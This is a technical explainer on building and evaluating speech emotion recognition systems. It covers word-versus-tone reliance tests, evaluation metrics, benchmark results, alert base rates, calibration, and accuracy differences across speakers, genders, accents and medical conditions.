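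Probes can also make an encoder look worse than it is. In their later comparison, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues predicted average pitch from the best encoder's vectors with a correlation of 0.96, but pitch variation with only 0.24. Pitch variation matters more for recognizing emotion, because average pitch depends mostly on who is speaking. However, they averaged the vectors over each recording before applying a simple linear probe. This preserves the mean pitch but can cancel out the rises and falls, so the vectors for individual moments may contain more information about pitch variation than the probe could find.

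The choice of training data can influence whether a model uses words or sound. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports that training an audio model on spoken words paired with transcriptions raised its keyword recognition by 76 points but lowered its emotion recognition accuracy on RAVDESS from 35% to 21%. Brief further training on CREMA-D, a much smaller corpus in which actors say the same sentences in different emotions, raised RAVDESS accuracy to between 51% and 54% and lowered keyword accuracy by only five or six points. The model therefore had room for both kinds of information, and had lost information about tone because the spoken-word training didn't reward keeping it.

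### Four checks a builder can run

A model that uses only the words will give the same answer when the same sentence is spoken in different tones. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested five speech language models on recordings of neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. The models scored between 17 and 35% from the audio, where guessing would give 12.5%. Adding the transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 35 to 42% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34 to 20%.

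Wang and colleagues measured 65% for the same Qwen2.5-Omni on RAVDESS, so results depend heavily on the recordings and the wording of the question. It is best to record a few people saying the product's typical sentences in several tones.

The score also needs a fair comparison, because a model can be right by favouring a common answer. Chen and colleagues calculate the accuracy expected from luck as

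Σ p_i q_i

where p_i is the share of the model's answers that are emotion i, and q_i is the share of recordings with that label. Suppose a model chooses between neutral and angry, and answers "neutral" 80% of the time on a set that is 60% neutral. It would be right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time even if its answers had nothing to do with the recordings.

**Words that contradict the tone.** *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech language models on 104 sentences spoken by speech synthesisers in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. The instructions were to use only tone of voice and to "Ignore word meaning". The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the voice and the percentage that matched the words, as ranges across three synthesisers. The first two columns are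 for sentences that name the emotion, such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"

| Model | Matched the voice | Matched the words | Matched the voice, neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 26 | 96–97 | 30–38 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25–29 | 94–100 | 38–41 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26 | 97–99 | 21–27 |
| SALMONN | 27–29 | 80–90 | 26–37 |
| Classifier trained on emotional speech | 48–53 | 27–31 | 47–50 |

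Scores of about 25% for the voice result from following the words, though guessing would produce the same score. Each sentence occurs in all four tones, one of which matches the words, so a model that always follows the words will match the voice exactly a quarter of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 did this with one synthesiser.

In a listening test, people identified the intended emotion in 39 to 62% of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser, and in 71% of real recordings. The classifier had an advantage because it had trained on the corpus that supplied the reference voices. But unclear emotion in the voices cannot explain why models followed the words up to 100% of the time after being told to ignore them. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to newer ones.

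A builder could test a model on the 378 synthetic Chinese and English clips from *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In one, the speaker offers birthday wishes in the perfunctory tone of someone who dislikes the recipient. Twelve people checked the clips and removed any with an unclear tone. Peng and colleagues also propose a model with separate paths for sound and words. Whisper transcribes the words, and the sound is processed by an encoder built for generating speech, which has to preserve how a voice sounds.

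Conflicts between words and voice seem to reduce accuracy less in ordinary recordings. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) scored how far the emotion of the words differed from that of the voice in three existing corpora. When OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 was given both audio and transcript, an increase of one standard deviation in this score multiplied its odds of an error by 1.15 to 1.25. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 would raise an error rate of 20% to 23%. The effect was not statistically clear for the other models they tested on conversation and online videos.

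Jing and Laban may have missed some conflicts because they estimated the emotion of the voice with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast. Such a model partly uses the words to estimate valence.

A builder can make the words unintelligible with a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above, say, 400 Hz. Filtered speech sounds like a neighbour talking through a wall, with melody and rhythm but few recognisable words. The filter also removes the high-frequency energy that helps to identify anger, and most of the sound of a whisper. If the model's accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of these sounds rather than the loss of the words, so the builder should also play the filtered clips to a few people and see how much emotion they can still recognise.

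Models can also be tested on laughs, sighs and breaths, which contain no words. The models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 16 to 23% on these sounds, below the 33% they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion.

If a model given only the transcript scores as well as a model given the audio, the audio model's score is not evidence that it uses tone. In the comparison of 43 models, HuBERT scored 57% on MSP-Podcast from audio, and the language model Llama-2 scored 56% from transcripts.

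A builder using a speech language model should run it with and without the audio. Jing and Laban did this with gpt-audio-1.5. On eNTERFACE, a set of acted sentences, audio raised accuracy from 81–85% to 87–91%, depending on the prompt. On dialogue from *Friends*, it lowered accuracy from about 60% to 54–58%.

Comparing one model on text with a different model on audio can make a difference between the models look like an effect of the sound. On the eNTERFACE transcripts, GPT-5.2 and gpt-audio-1.5 were about equally accurate. But gpt-audio-1.5 made fewer errors on sentences where words and tone conflicted more, while the amount of conflict had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's errors.

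### When to use the words

Words are good evidence of how someone feels. A caller who says "This is the third time I've rung about this" is probably annoyed, even if their voice is level. A system that decides which callers to pass to a supervisor should use both words and tone. Adding transcripts raised the macro-F1 of Feng and colleagues' frozen Whisper system from 0.38 to 0.40. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that transcripts raised the CCC from 0.70 to 0.73 for valence and from 0.65 to 0.67 for arousal. The gains are small, possibly because the encoders had already picked up many of the words.

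A model that relies on the words is unsuitable when the product needs to know what the tone adds. In sarcasm and polite anger, for example, the words suggest the wrong emotion. Relying on the words also distorts comparisons with a speaker's baseline. If the valence score drops whenever a user mentions a broken boiler, a chart of the user's week will show changes of topic as changes in mood. A company that promises customers it will analyse their tone but not what they say cannot honestly use a valence score that depends on the words.

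An assistant may count the same evidence twice if it gives a language model both the transcript and an emotion score that depends on the words. For example, if a user calls a flight "dreadful", the word appears in the transcript and also makes the valence score more negative. The assistant may treat the score as independent evidence and become too confident that the user is upset.

For an assistant like the one in the car-service example, a sensible design estimates arousal from the sound and uses the language model to estimate pleasantness from the transcript and the situation. Sound should be enough for arousal because the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model barely used words for that scale. The language model would receive "Fine, do it tomorrow" with a note that the owner sounds more aroused than usual. If the garage has already cancelled twice, annoyance is the more likely explanation.

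## Testing accuracy on speakers the model has not heard

The note that the car owner sounds more aroused than usual is useful only if the model is usually right about speakers who were not in its training data. A reliable test uses new speakers, natural speech and a score that doesn't mainly reflect accuracy on neutral turns.

### Keeping the speakers apart

In a speaker-independent test, each person's recordings go entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data. Otherwise the model can learn how particular people sound when they are angry, which doesn't help with a new speaker. The 99% score on German speech described earlier came from a test in which the same actor supplied both the training and test recordings. Builders also need a third group, the validation speakers, to compare settings. They should use the test speakers only once, at the end, because if they try fifty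 settings on the test speakers and report the best score, that score will be partly luck.

Having few speakers in a corpus limits how a model can be tested on new ones. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested speech language models on 35 corpora in 15 languages. Where a corpus had no official split and more than six speakers, they generally divided the speakers into four groups and tested on each in turn. With four to six speakers, they held out one speaker at a time. With fewer than four, they split the clips at random, so those scores are not speaker-independent.

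Giving a model information about the speaker's voice can make it less accurate on speakers it has not heard. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues gave one of their models a vector describing the speaker's voice, its average concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) on hidden test data fell from 0.57 to 0.55. About 80% of their recordings came from 26% of the speakers, so the model had probably overfitted to the most frequent voices.

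The test speech should also be natural, because acted emotion is clearer and so easier to recognize. After fine-tuning on each corpus, Qwen2-Audio had an average macro-F1 of 66% on acted speech and 40% on speech from podcasts, television and other everyday sources. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' best model, trained only on podcasts, had an average recall of 61% on new podcast speakers but 81% on EmoDB, a corpus of German actors. The acted speech was easier for the model even though it was unfamiliar and in a different language.

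### Scores that count rare emotions

Accuracy is the share of turns that a model labels correctly. In most conversations the commonest label is neutral, so a program can have high accuracy without recognising any emotion. The usual alternatives start from two quantities for each class:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

For anger, TP is the number of angry turns labelled angry, FN the angry turns labelled something else, and FP the other turns labelled angry. Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the mean of the recalls over C classes, and macro-F1 is the mean of a score that combines recall with precision:

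UAR = (1/C) Σ recall(c)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = (1/C) Σ F1(c)

Suppose a test set has 80 neutral turns, 10 angry and 10 sad. One program always answers "neutral", and a second tries to identify the emotion in each turn.

| | Always neutral | Real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral turns right, of 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Angry turns right, of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Sad turns right, of 10 | 0 | 6 |
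| Accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| UAR | 33% | 68% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

By accuracy the useless program wins. UAR puts it at exactly the level of guessing among three classes.

UAR does not show how often a program raises false alarms. Suppose the second program calls 18 turns angry, of which 7 are. Its recall for anger is still 70%, but its precision is only 39%, which lowers its macro-F1. However, macro-F1 depends on the mix of emotions in the test set, so two scores are comparable only if their test sets have a similar mix. If the same program made each kind of mistake at the same rate on equal numbers of neutral, angry and sad turns, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.59 to about 0.68.

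For scales such as arousal, the CCC (defined earlier) serves a similar purpose. Suppose listeners rate eight turns at 4, one at 2 and one at 6. A program that always answers 4 is wrong by only 0.4 points on average, but its CCC is 0. A program that always answers one point above the listeners' rating is wrong by 1 point on average, but its CCC is 0.62. The second program is far more useful because a builder can subtract the constant error.

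### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

The 2025 challenge on MSP-Podcast is probably the best public test of these methods on natural English speech. Reddy Naini and colleagues count 93 research teams that took part. In the category task, systems chose among anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral. The organisers kept the test labels secret. They used 400 test clips of each emotion, so random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.125.

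The leading scores were slightly above 0.4. Feng and colleagues, who finished among the top three teams, scored just over 0.41 by combining three models. Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, report 0.398 for a system that included pitch as a separate input. In a similar competition a year earlier, the best team scored about 0.35. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) gives the 2025 organisers' baseline as 0.33, but apparently on development data, because the CCCs it lists for that baseline are higher than those in the official test results.

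A macro-F1 of 0.41 is low for a product, but the test was harder than ordinary conversation in one way and easier in another. It was harder because it had as much contempt and fear as neutral speech, and easier because it left out every clip on which the annotators could not agree.

Reddy Naini and colleagues single out combining audio and text models as effective, and *MEDUSA* (2025) describes the winning entry in the category task, which was also multimodal. On validation data, adding transcripts to Feng and colleagues' WavLM model raised accuracy by five percentage points but macro-F1 only from 0.376 to 0.389, so the words probably helped mostly with the common emotions. The macro-F1 gain was slightly smaller than the one already described for their Whisper model. Averaging three systems instead of using one helped about as much as adding text.

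Lertpetchpun and colleagues won the other task, estimating arousal, valence and dominance, with an average CCC of 0.608 against the organisers' baseline of 0.580. Their winning entry averaged two models. On the hidden test set, their WavLM model averaged 0.52 from audio and 0.57 with text, though the two versions may have differed in other ways. Neither version beat the baseline. The version with text fell from 0.66 on validation data to 0.57 on the test set, which is a good reason to distrust any score a vendor measured on the data it used to choose settings.

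### Forty-three models under the same conditions

Published scores are hard to compare because each team tunes its own model more carefully than its rivals' models. In a 2025 replication study, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained 43 audio models with the same settings and tested them on FAU-AIBO, the recordings of children with a robot dog, and on four emotions from MSP-Podcast. The models ranged from small networks using measured features, like those of 2009, to recent speech encoders.

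On MSP-Podcast, the best model, a version of wav2vec 2.0, had a UAR of .609, compared with .250 for guessing. Other researchers had already trained it on an earlier release of the same corpus to estimate arousal, valence and dominance, which gave it an advantage. The team then tried several optimisers and learning rates (which control how training adjusts the weights) on the five best models. The best model's UAR rose from .609 to .650 and a large HuBERT's from .570 to .624, while the other three barely changed. A published gain of five points may therefore come from more tuning rather than a better design. The .650 also slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the team chose the settings with the best test scores to see how far the models could go.

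On FAU-AIBO, a combination of the best 2009 challenge entries reached an unweighted average recall (UAR) of .712 with two classes and .440 with five. The best results in the replication 15 years later were .717 and .454, and the uncertainty range around each includes the 2009 figure.

Newer and larger models did not reliably score higher. On MSP-Podcast, the rank correlation between a model's score and its year was .05, and between its score and its number of weights .03. Both estimates are very uncertain, with intervals from roughly −.3 to .4. Pretraining may still help, since the four best models on MSP-Podcast were all large pretrained speech encoders. The correlations are low partly because ten of the 43 models, including several other encoders, scored exactly at chance, probably because the shared settings did not suit them. The study also left out speech language models and did not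 compare different sizes of one design. These results give builders reason to test a model rather than rely on its release date.

The team tested the models in noise by mixing every podcast clip with a city recording at equal power. The best untuned model's score fell from .609 to .546, a loss of nearly a fifth of its margin over guessing. The models' ranking hardly changed, so a builder can choose a model by testing on clean speech, but has to test it in realistic noise to know how well it will work.

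The team also examined the vectors from seven of the encoders. In all seven, average pitch was much easier to recover than pitch variation. The models that scored best on emotion generally also held the most information about pitch, loudness and voice quality.

### Speech language models

VoxEmo tests two previous-generation speech language models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and its main result is that the wording of the question can change a model's score. Zhang and colleagues asked about each clip in five ways. In some they asked directly for the emotion, and in others they first asked for a transcript, a description of the voice or an explanation. For Qwen2-Audio, the best and worst wordings differed by more than 20 points of macro-F1 on 11 corpora, and by 49 on one.

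Qwen2-Audio's score on CREMA-D, where actors say the same sentences in different emotions, fell from 66% to 20% when the prompt asked for a transcript first. The transcript drew the model's attention to the words, which didn't help it identify the emotion. On natural speech, asking for a transcript helped the same model on six of seven corpora, but it never helped Audio Flamingo 3. A prompt that works for one model and one kind of speech may therefore fail for another.

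Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 both scored below conventional classifiers on all 30 corpora where a comparison was possible. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-Audio's score by 24 points on average, and it then beat the conventional classifier on ten of the corpora. Audio Flamingo 3 gained only ten points and got worse on some corpora, although its original training data already included IEMOCAP and *Friends* dialogue.

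Zhang and colleagues also combined the answers to all five wordings by voting, which usually improved the results. They report that this raised Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on CREMA-D from 61.9 to 68.3%, but their table lists 68.3% as the micro-F1, which pools all the clips and so gives common emotions more weight. The macro-F1 fell slightly, to 61.0%.

*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Besimple AI, tests newer commercial systems on 280 English clips averaging 30 seconds, with 40 for each of seven emotions. For each task, a speaker performed one short script in three emotions. The script suited all three, so the words gave few clues to the emotion. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with 44% correct, followed by Hume AI's prosody model and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at 38%. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 came last of the six systems with 28%.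 Guessing would give 14%.

The table gives recall and precision across all six systems, and the highest recall of any one system.

| Emotion | Recall | Precision | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 76% | 24% | 98% |
| Happy | 41% | 40% | 63% |
| Angry | 38% | 62% | 58% |
| Sad | 38% | 37% | 70% |
| Disgusted | 22% | 41% | 73% |
| Fearful | 15% | 78% | 33% |
| Surprised | 15% | 36% | 40% |

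The systems recognised neutral speech so often mainly because they answered "neutral" 45% of the time, though only about 14% of the clips were neutral. Chen and colleagues found that other speech language models also answered "neutral" too often when the words were neutral, so these systems may have been relying on the words too.

This habit would make the systems look better in ordinary use. If 80% of turns were neutral and the rest were divided evenly among the other six emotions, the same recall for each emotion would give an accuracy of about 67%, up from 35% in the benchmark. The systems also differ widely in which emotions they recognise, which the average doesn't show. Hume AI's model recognised 40% of surprised clips and none of the fearful ones, while Gemini recognised a third of the fearful clips and almost none of the surprised ones. A builder who needs to detect fear should choose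 a system by its recall on fearful clips, not its overall accuracy.

Debaupte and colleagues also grouped the emotions into positive, neutral and negative, leaving out surprise. Gemini scored 66% on this task, and they conclude that current models judge valence more easily than separate emotions. But four of the six remaining emotions are negative. A program that always answered "negative" would score 67%, so the result is not evidence that any of the systems can judge valence.

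The clips are acted speech in American accents, recorded without background noise, and only one reviewer checked each clip. The published margins of error, about six points either way for Gemini, were calculated as if every clip were independent. They are probably too narrow, because all 280 clips came from 52 speaker accounts, and clips from the same person tend to be similarly easy or hard to classify.

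### How people compare

People find this task difficult too. The Italian corpus Emozionalmente allows the most direct comparison between people and models, because both have been tested on naming which of seven emotions its speakers were asked to perform. In the study by Giordano and colleagues described earlier, individual listeners were right 66% of the time and panels of five 79%. In VoxEmo, Qwen2-Audio was right 27% of the time at best when given only a question. After fine-tuning it reached 75%, between the scores for individual listeners and panels, but it had been trained on thousands of clips from the same corpus and the listeners had not.

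Other comparisons with human listeners are less favourable to the models or less clear. On improvised English clips, the best model in Geng and colleagues' experiment scored between the Chinese and German listeners. VocalAffectBench has no human score. Its makers kept only clips in which the reviewer heard the requested emotion, so that reviewer would score 100%.

With natural speech, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers use the listeners' most common vote instead. To compare a model fairly with a human listener, a builder can hold out one rater, so that the rater's own vote doesn't count toward the majority, and score both the rater and the model against the most common answer among the others. MSP-Podcast includes the individual votes needed to do this. If the held-out raters agree with the others 60% of the time, a model that scores 58% is nearly as good as another person, and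 a claim of 90% would be suspect.

People and models can make different mistakes even when their scores are equal. On FAU-AIBO, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared how much annotators disagreed on each clip with how much models disagreed, and found correlations of only .33 with two classes and .20 with five. A model can therefore fail on a clip that any person would find obvious, and users are likely to forgive that less readily than an understandable mistake.

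### Why most alerts about a rare emotion are wrong

Suppose a call centre wants an alert when a caller sounds distressed. Its model has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that it detects 70% of distressed turns, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it raises no alert on 90% of the others. If 5% of turns are distressed, then 50 of every 1,000 are, and the model detects 35 of them. It also raises an alert on 10% of the other 950, which is 95 turns. In total, 35 of the 130 alerts, or 27%, are correct.

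If s is the sensitivity, k the specificity and b the base rate (the share of turns that are distressed), then

share of alerts that are correct = s·b / (s·b + (1 − k)(1 − b))

The same model looks very different at other base rates.

| Distressed turns | Correct alerts per 1,000 turns | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
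| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% |

A vendor that tests on equal numbers of distressed and calm turns can truthfully report that 88% of its alerts are correct, but if 5% of a customer's turns are distressed, nearly three in four alerts will be wrong. The same applies to fear in VocalAffectBench. The six systems answered "fearful" 46 times and were right 36 times, or 78%. The ten mistakes came from about 1,440 other clips, but if fear made up 1% of turns, that error rate would leave about 18% of "fearful" answers correct.

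When an emotion is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alerts more than catching extra cases does. In the call centre, raising the sensitivity from 70% to 100% would make 34% of alerts correct. Raising the specificity from 90% to 96.3% instead would make half of them correct.

Another remedy is to wait for two alerts in a row. If the model's mistakes were independent, about 72% of double alerts would be correct, on the simplifying assumption that both turns are distressed or neither is. The price is that the model would detect only 49% of distressed pairs. The real improvement will be smaller, because someone whose ordinary voice sounds tense to the model will set it off again and again. (The next section deals with such differences between speakers.)

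### When to act, ask or abstain

Whether a 27% chance is good enough depends on what the system does with it. Let p be the probability that the speaker is distressed, B the benefit of helping someone who is, and H the harm of treating a calm person as distressed. Acting is better than doing nothing if

p > H / (B + H)

Giving a shorter reply does almost no harm to a contented user. If the benefit to an upset user is five times the harm to a contented one, the system should act whenever p, the probability that the user is upset, is above 17%, so an alert that is right 27% of the time is good enough. If the harm equals the benefit, as it might when an assistant says "You seem upset", p has to exceed 50%.

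Asking the user is often better than acting straight away or doing nothing. Suppose a question causes the user a small annoyance, c, and the answer reveals what the user needs. Asking then beats doing nothing when p is above c / B, and beats acting straight away when p is below 1 − c / H. With invented values of 10 for B, 5 for H and 1 for c, the system should do nothing when p is below 10%, ask when it is between 10% and 80% (which includes the 27% case), and act when it is above 80%.

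The assistant should ask what the person wants, not how they feel. It could ask the car owner, "Shall I just book it?", which is reasonable to ask anyone. "Are you annoyed?" is more intrusive, and people who are annoyed may say no.

Actions that are hard to undo, such as calling an emergency contact or closing an account, have such a large H that a voice estimate alone should almost never trigger them. Debaupte and colleagues similarly recommend using emotion estimates as one uncertain signal among others, and only after testing on the product's own speech.

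A system should give no estimate when it has little to base one on, such as after a half-second "no", in heavy noise, or in a language it was not tested on. It should record "no estimate" rather than "neutral", because a language model that receives "neutral" may treat it as evidence that the user is calm.

Abstaining makes a model's scores look better, so builders should report how many turns it left unanswered. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 turns, including only 20 of the 50 in which the speaker is distressed. If it detects distress in 16 of those 20, its sensitivity is 80% on the turns it answered but 32% overall.

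### Checking the probabilities

All these thresholds depend on p being well calibrated, which means that the speaker is distressed in about 40% of the turns to which the model gives a 40% chance of distress, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, a builder can collect turns from speakers who were not in the training data, have listeners label each turn, and group the turns by the model's predicted probability. Here is an invented result for 1,000 turns.

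| Average stated probability | Turns | Distressed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 850 | 15 | 2% |
| 40% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 80% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

This model is overconfident. Predictions to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct only about 40% of the time, so under the rules above the system would act when it should ask.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between stated and actual shares, weighted by the number of turns in each group. Here it is about 0.07, which is misleadingly low because 85% of the turns are in the lowest group. Accuracy has the same problem. A builder should look at the groups in which the system would ask or act.

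A builder can correct the probabilities simply by replacing each predicted probability with the share observed in its group, or by fitting a smooth curve that maps predicted probabilities to observed shares. The builder should then check the corrected values on another set of speakers. Each group also needs enough turns to estimate the share reliably. If 20 of a group's 50 turns are distressed, the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 54%, and the range is wider if a few people supplied most of the turns.

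Most of the turns in this check should be a random sample of the product's own traffic, which also gives an estimate of the base rate of distress. If speakers are distressed in 5% of turns, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 20 such turns, so the builder will probably need to label extra turns that the model scored high for distress and correct for not choosing them at random. The builder should repeat the check when the product reaches new customers or the base rate changes.

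When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model, to give each emotion a probability, it was often overconfident, and with one wording of the request 93% of its answers were not in a usable format. Counting votes across the five wordings brought the results closer to the spread of listeners' opinions on most measures. But five votes can only give probabilities in steps of 20%, and an emotion with no votes gets zero even if some listeners heard it. The builder should treat an emotion's share of the votes as a score, and use a table like the one above to look up how often answers with that score are right.

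## Why accuracy differs from one speaker to another

A model can recognise one speaker's emotions nearly every time and another's hardly ever, and its overall score does not show this. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024), in *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition*, scored a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model on each speaker in an MSP-Podcast test set. Its unweighted average recall (UAR) over four emotions was .567 on all the clips together, compared with .25 for guessing. The median UAR for individual speakers was .413, and the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

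Some of the extreme scores probably come from speakers with very few clips, since someone with two clips can only score 0, 0.5 or 1. A speaker's score also depends on how the software treats emotions that the speaker never expressed. But the median across speakers gives each person equal weight, so it is closer to what a customer experiences than the pooled score, which is dominated by people who talk a lot.

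### Measuring inequality between speakers

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it works for accuracy too. If u_i is the score of speaker i, N the number of speakers and μ their mean score, then

G = Σ|u_i − u_j| / (2N²μ)

The sum covers every pair of speakers in both orders. G is 0 if everyone has the same score and approaches 1 if one speaker out of many has a score above zero. (Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller print the formula without the 2N², but their definition in words includes it.)

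Suppose a system's accuracy for four speakers is .8, .7, .6 and .3, with a mean of .6. The differences between the six pairs are .1, .2, .5, .1, .4 and .3, which add up to 1.6, or 3.2 if each pair is counted in both orders. Dividing 3.2 by 2 × 4² × .6 = 19.2 gives a Gini coefficient (G) of .17.

In their replication study of 43 models, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues calculated G for every model that beat guessing. It averaged .329 on MSP-Podcast, but only .078 on FAU-AIBO with two classes and .139 with five. The children in FAU-AIBO, who all talked to the same robot dog, are probably more alike than podcast speakers. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because guessing between two classes already gives .5, and if no speaker scores below that, G cannot exceed about .17. Comparing G only between models on the same task is therefore safest. On MSP-Podcast, models with higher accuracy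 also tended to be more equally accurate across speakers, with a rank correlation of −.34 between UAR and G. On FAU-AIBO, UAR and G were almost unrelated, and larger models tended to be less equally accurate across speakers.

G also has two weaknesses. It is 0 for a model that is equally useless for everyone, and luck inflates it. If a model had a 57% chance of being right about every clip, and each speaker had 20 clips, luck alone would produce a G of about .11.

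A builder who cares most about the worst-served users can replace the ordinary mean with another measure from economics:

W = (mean of u_i^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 0, W is the ordinary mean, which is .60 for the four speakers above. With α = 1, it is the geometric mean. With α = 2, it is .52 for the same speakers, and as α grows it approaches their lowest score, .3. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller suggest a large α for health applications, where a minimum standard for every user may matter more than the average.

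### Personal expressiveness

Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, fitted statistical models to more than 3,000 minutes of speech in which people deliberately expressed emotions. Differences between individuals, cultures and sexes contributed more to the predictions than shared links between emotion and prosody. A model trained on people whose pitch rises by three semitones when they are annoyed may classify an annoyed user as neutral if that user's pitch rises by only half a semitone.

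Changing the model may not help a user whose emotions are hard to detect. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, compared eight models on the 19 MSP-Podcast test speakers who had more than 200 clips each. The best models did about equally well for most speakers, but every model did badly on at least one. The same speakers tended to be difficult for different models. For arousal, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings of the speakers was between .73 and .96, though for valence it fell as low as .33. The other 41 test speakers had too few clips for a reliable score, so we can't tell from this study how common hard-to-read speakers are.

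### Gender, age, language and accent

Gender accounts for most of the variation in average pitch between people, as described earlier, so a model could mistake a naturally high voice for an aroused one. *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for this. The test sorts speakers by average pitch into three groups (up to 145 Hz, 145 to 190 Hz, and above 190 Hz) and compares the model's accuracy in each group with its overall accuracy.

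Measured gender gaps are often small on average but vary in direction. Wagner and colleagues' seven pretrained models estimated valence on MSP-Podcast slightly better for women, by .02 to .08 in concordance correlation. An older type of network without pretraining did .08 worse for women. Gaps for individual emotions can be larger but partly cancel out in the average. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examines models transferred between English and Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts. In one set of its results, a model scored 58% for men and 48% for women on neutral speech, but 58% for men and 70% for women on anger.

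Gender gaps in accuracy depend partly on the training data and the language. *CO-VADA* (2025) reports a gap of 0.28 between men and women in recall (the true-positive rate). Altering the voices in selected training clips reduced the gap to 0.23 without lowering macro-F1. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) reports signs of gender bias in HuBERT and WavLM models trained on acted English. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) compares speech language models on English, Japanese and German versions of the same material and finds that the gender gap depends strongly on the language. Giving the models text as well as audio did not reliably reduce the gap.

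Researchers have studied age much less. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a count in which only 5 of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over. Voices tend to become rougher and less steady with age, which raises jitter and shimmer, and a model trained on few older people may mistake the roughness for emotion. With so little data, it is hard to estimate how much this lowers accuracy.

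Accuracy dropped between Mandarin and German in Geng and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that language can matter more than gender. To test accents within English, Derington and colleagues use an archive in which everybody reads the same paragraph, and compare the model's outputs for five women and five men with each of 31 accents. If the model labels one accent angry much more often than the rest, it is probably reacting to the accent. The test needs no emotion labels, but with ten readers per accent, one irritable-sounding person can noticeably change a group's result.

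### Conditions that alter prosody

According to *(Dys)Prosody in Parkinson's Disease*, 70 to 90% of people with Parkinson's disease develop hypokinetic dysarthria, a speech disorder marked by flat pitch and loudness, a variable speaking rate and misplaced pauses. Vocal expression can narrow even without dysarthria. *Investigating emotions in Parkinson's disease* reports that 16 patients with no signs of the disorder used smaller ranges of pitch and loudness than 16 healthy people when saying the name "Anna" in a happy, sad or neutral tone.

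Poor muscle control does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Neural correlates of emotional prosody in Parkinson's disease*, a review of brain studies, points out that patients also have trouble recognising sadness in other people's voices, which requires almost no movement.

Parkinson's disease affects more than emotional tone. In *Assessment of Prosodic Communicative Efficiency in Parkinson's Disease*, Martens, Van Nuffelen and colleagues (2011) had three professional listeners judge what 18 patients and 18 healthy Dutch speakers were trying to convey. The healthy speakers were significantly better at imitating phrase boundaries, emphasis and sentence types. A program that detects questions from pitch may therefore miss some of a patient's questions.

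These studies did not test emotion recognisers, so the effect on accuracy is an inference. But a narrower range gives a model less variation from which to infer emotion, and flat, quiet speech with many pauses resembles the usual pattern for sadness, so an assistant might repeatedly label a contented patient as sad.

Depression tends to slow speech, lengthen pauses and flatten pitch. A model that labels such speech "sad" may be partly right, but the assistant could wrongly attribute the sadness to something it has just said. Some autistic speakers have an even tone and others have larger pitch swings than most people, so a model could miss emotion in one person and misreport it in another. People with severe hearing loss cannot fully monitor their own voices, and may speak loudly or at an unusual pitch when calm. The standard corpora do not label any of these conditions, so a good score on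 those corpora is weak evidence of accuracy for these speakers.

### Changes within one person

A cold can swell the vocal folds, which lowers the pitch and makes the voice hoarse, and a blocked nose changes the voice's resonance. Suppose a cold lowers the car owner's usual pitch from 170 to 155 Hz. The same annoyed rise of 1.9 semitones now reaches only 173 Hz, which is 0.3 semitones above the old baseline, so the system may miss the annoyance. When the owner is calm, the system may mistake the lower pitch for sadness.

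Tiredness can make speech slower and flatter, which a system can mistake for unhappiness. Because these changes last for hours or days, a builder can look for a shift that affects nearly every utterance, and compare new utterances with the past day as well as with the long-term baseline. But a baseline that adjusts within a day will also adjust to a day of real unhappiness, so the system may miss it.

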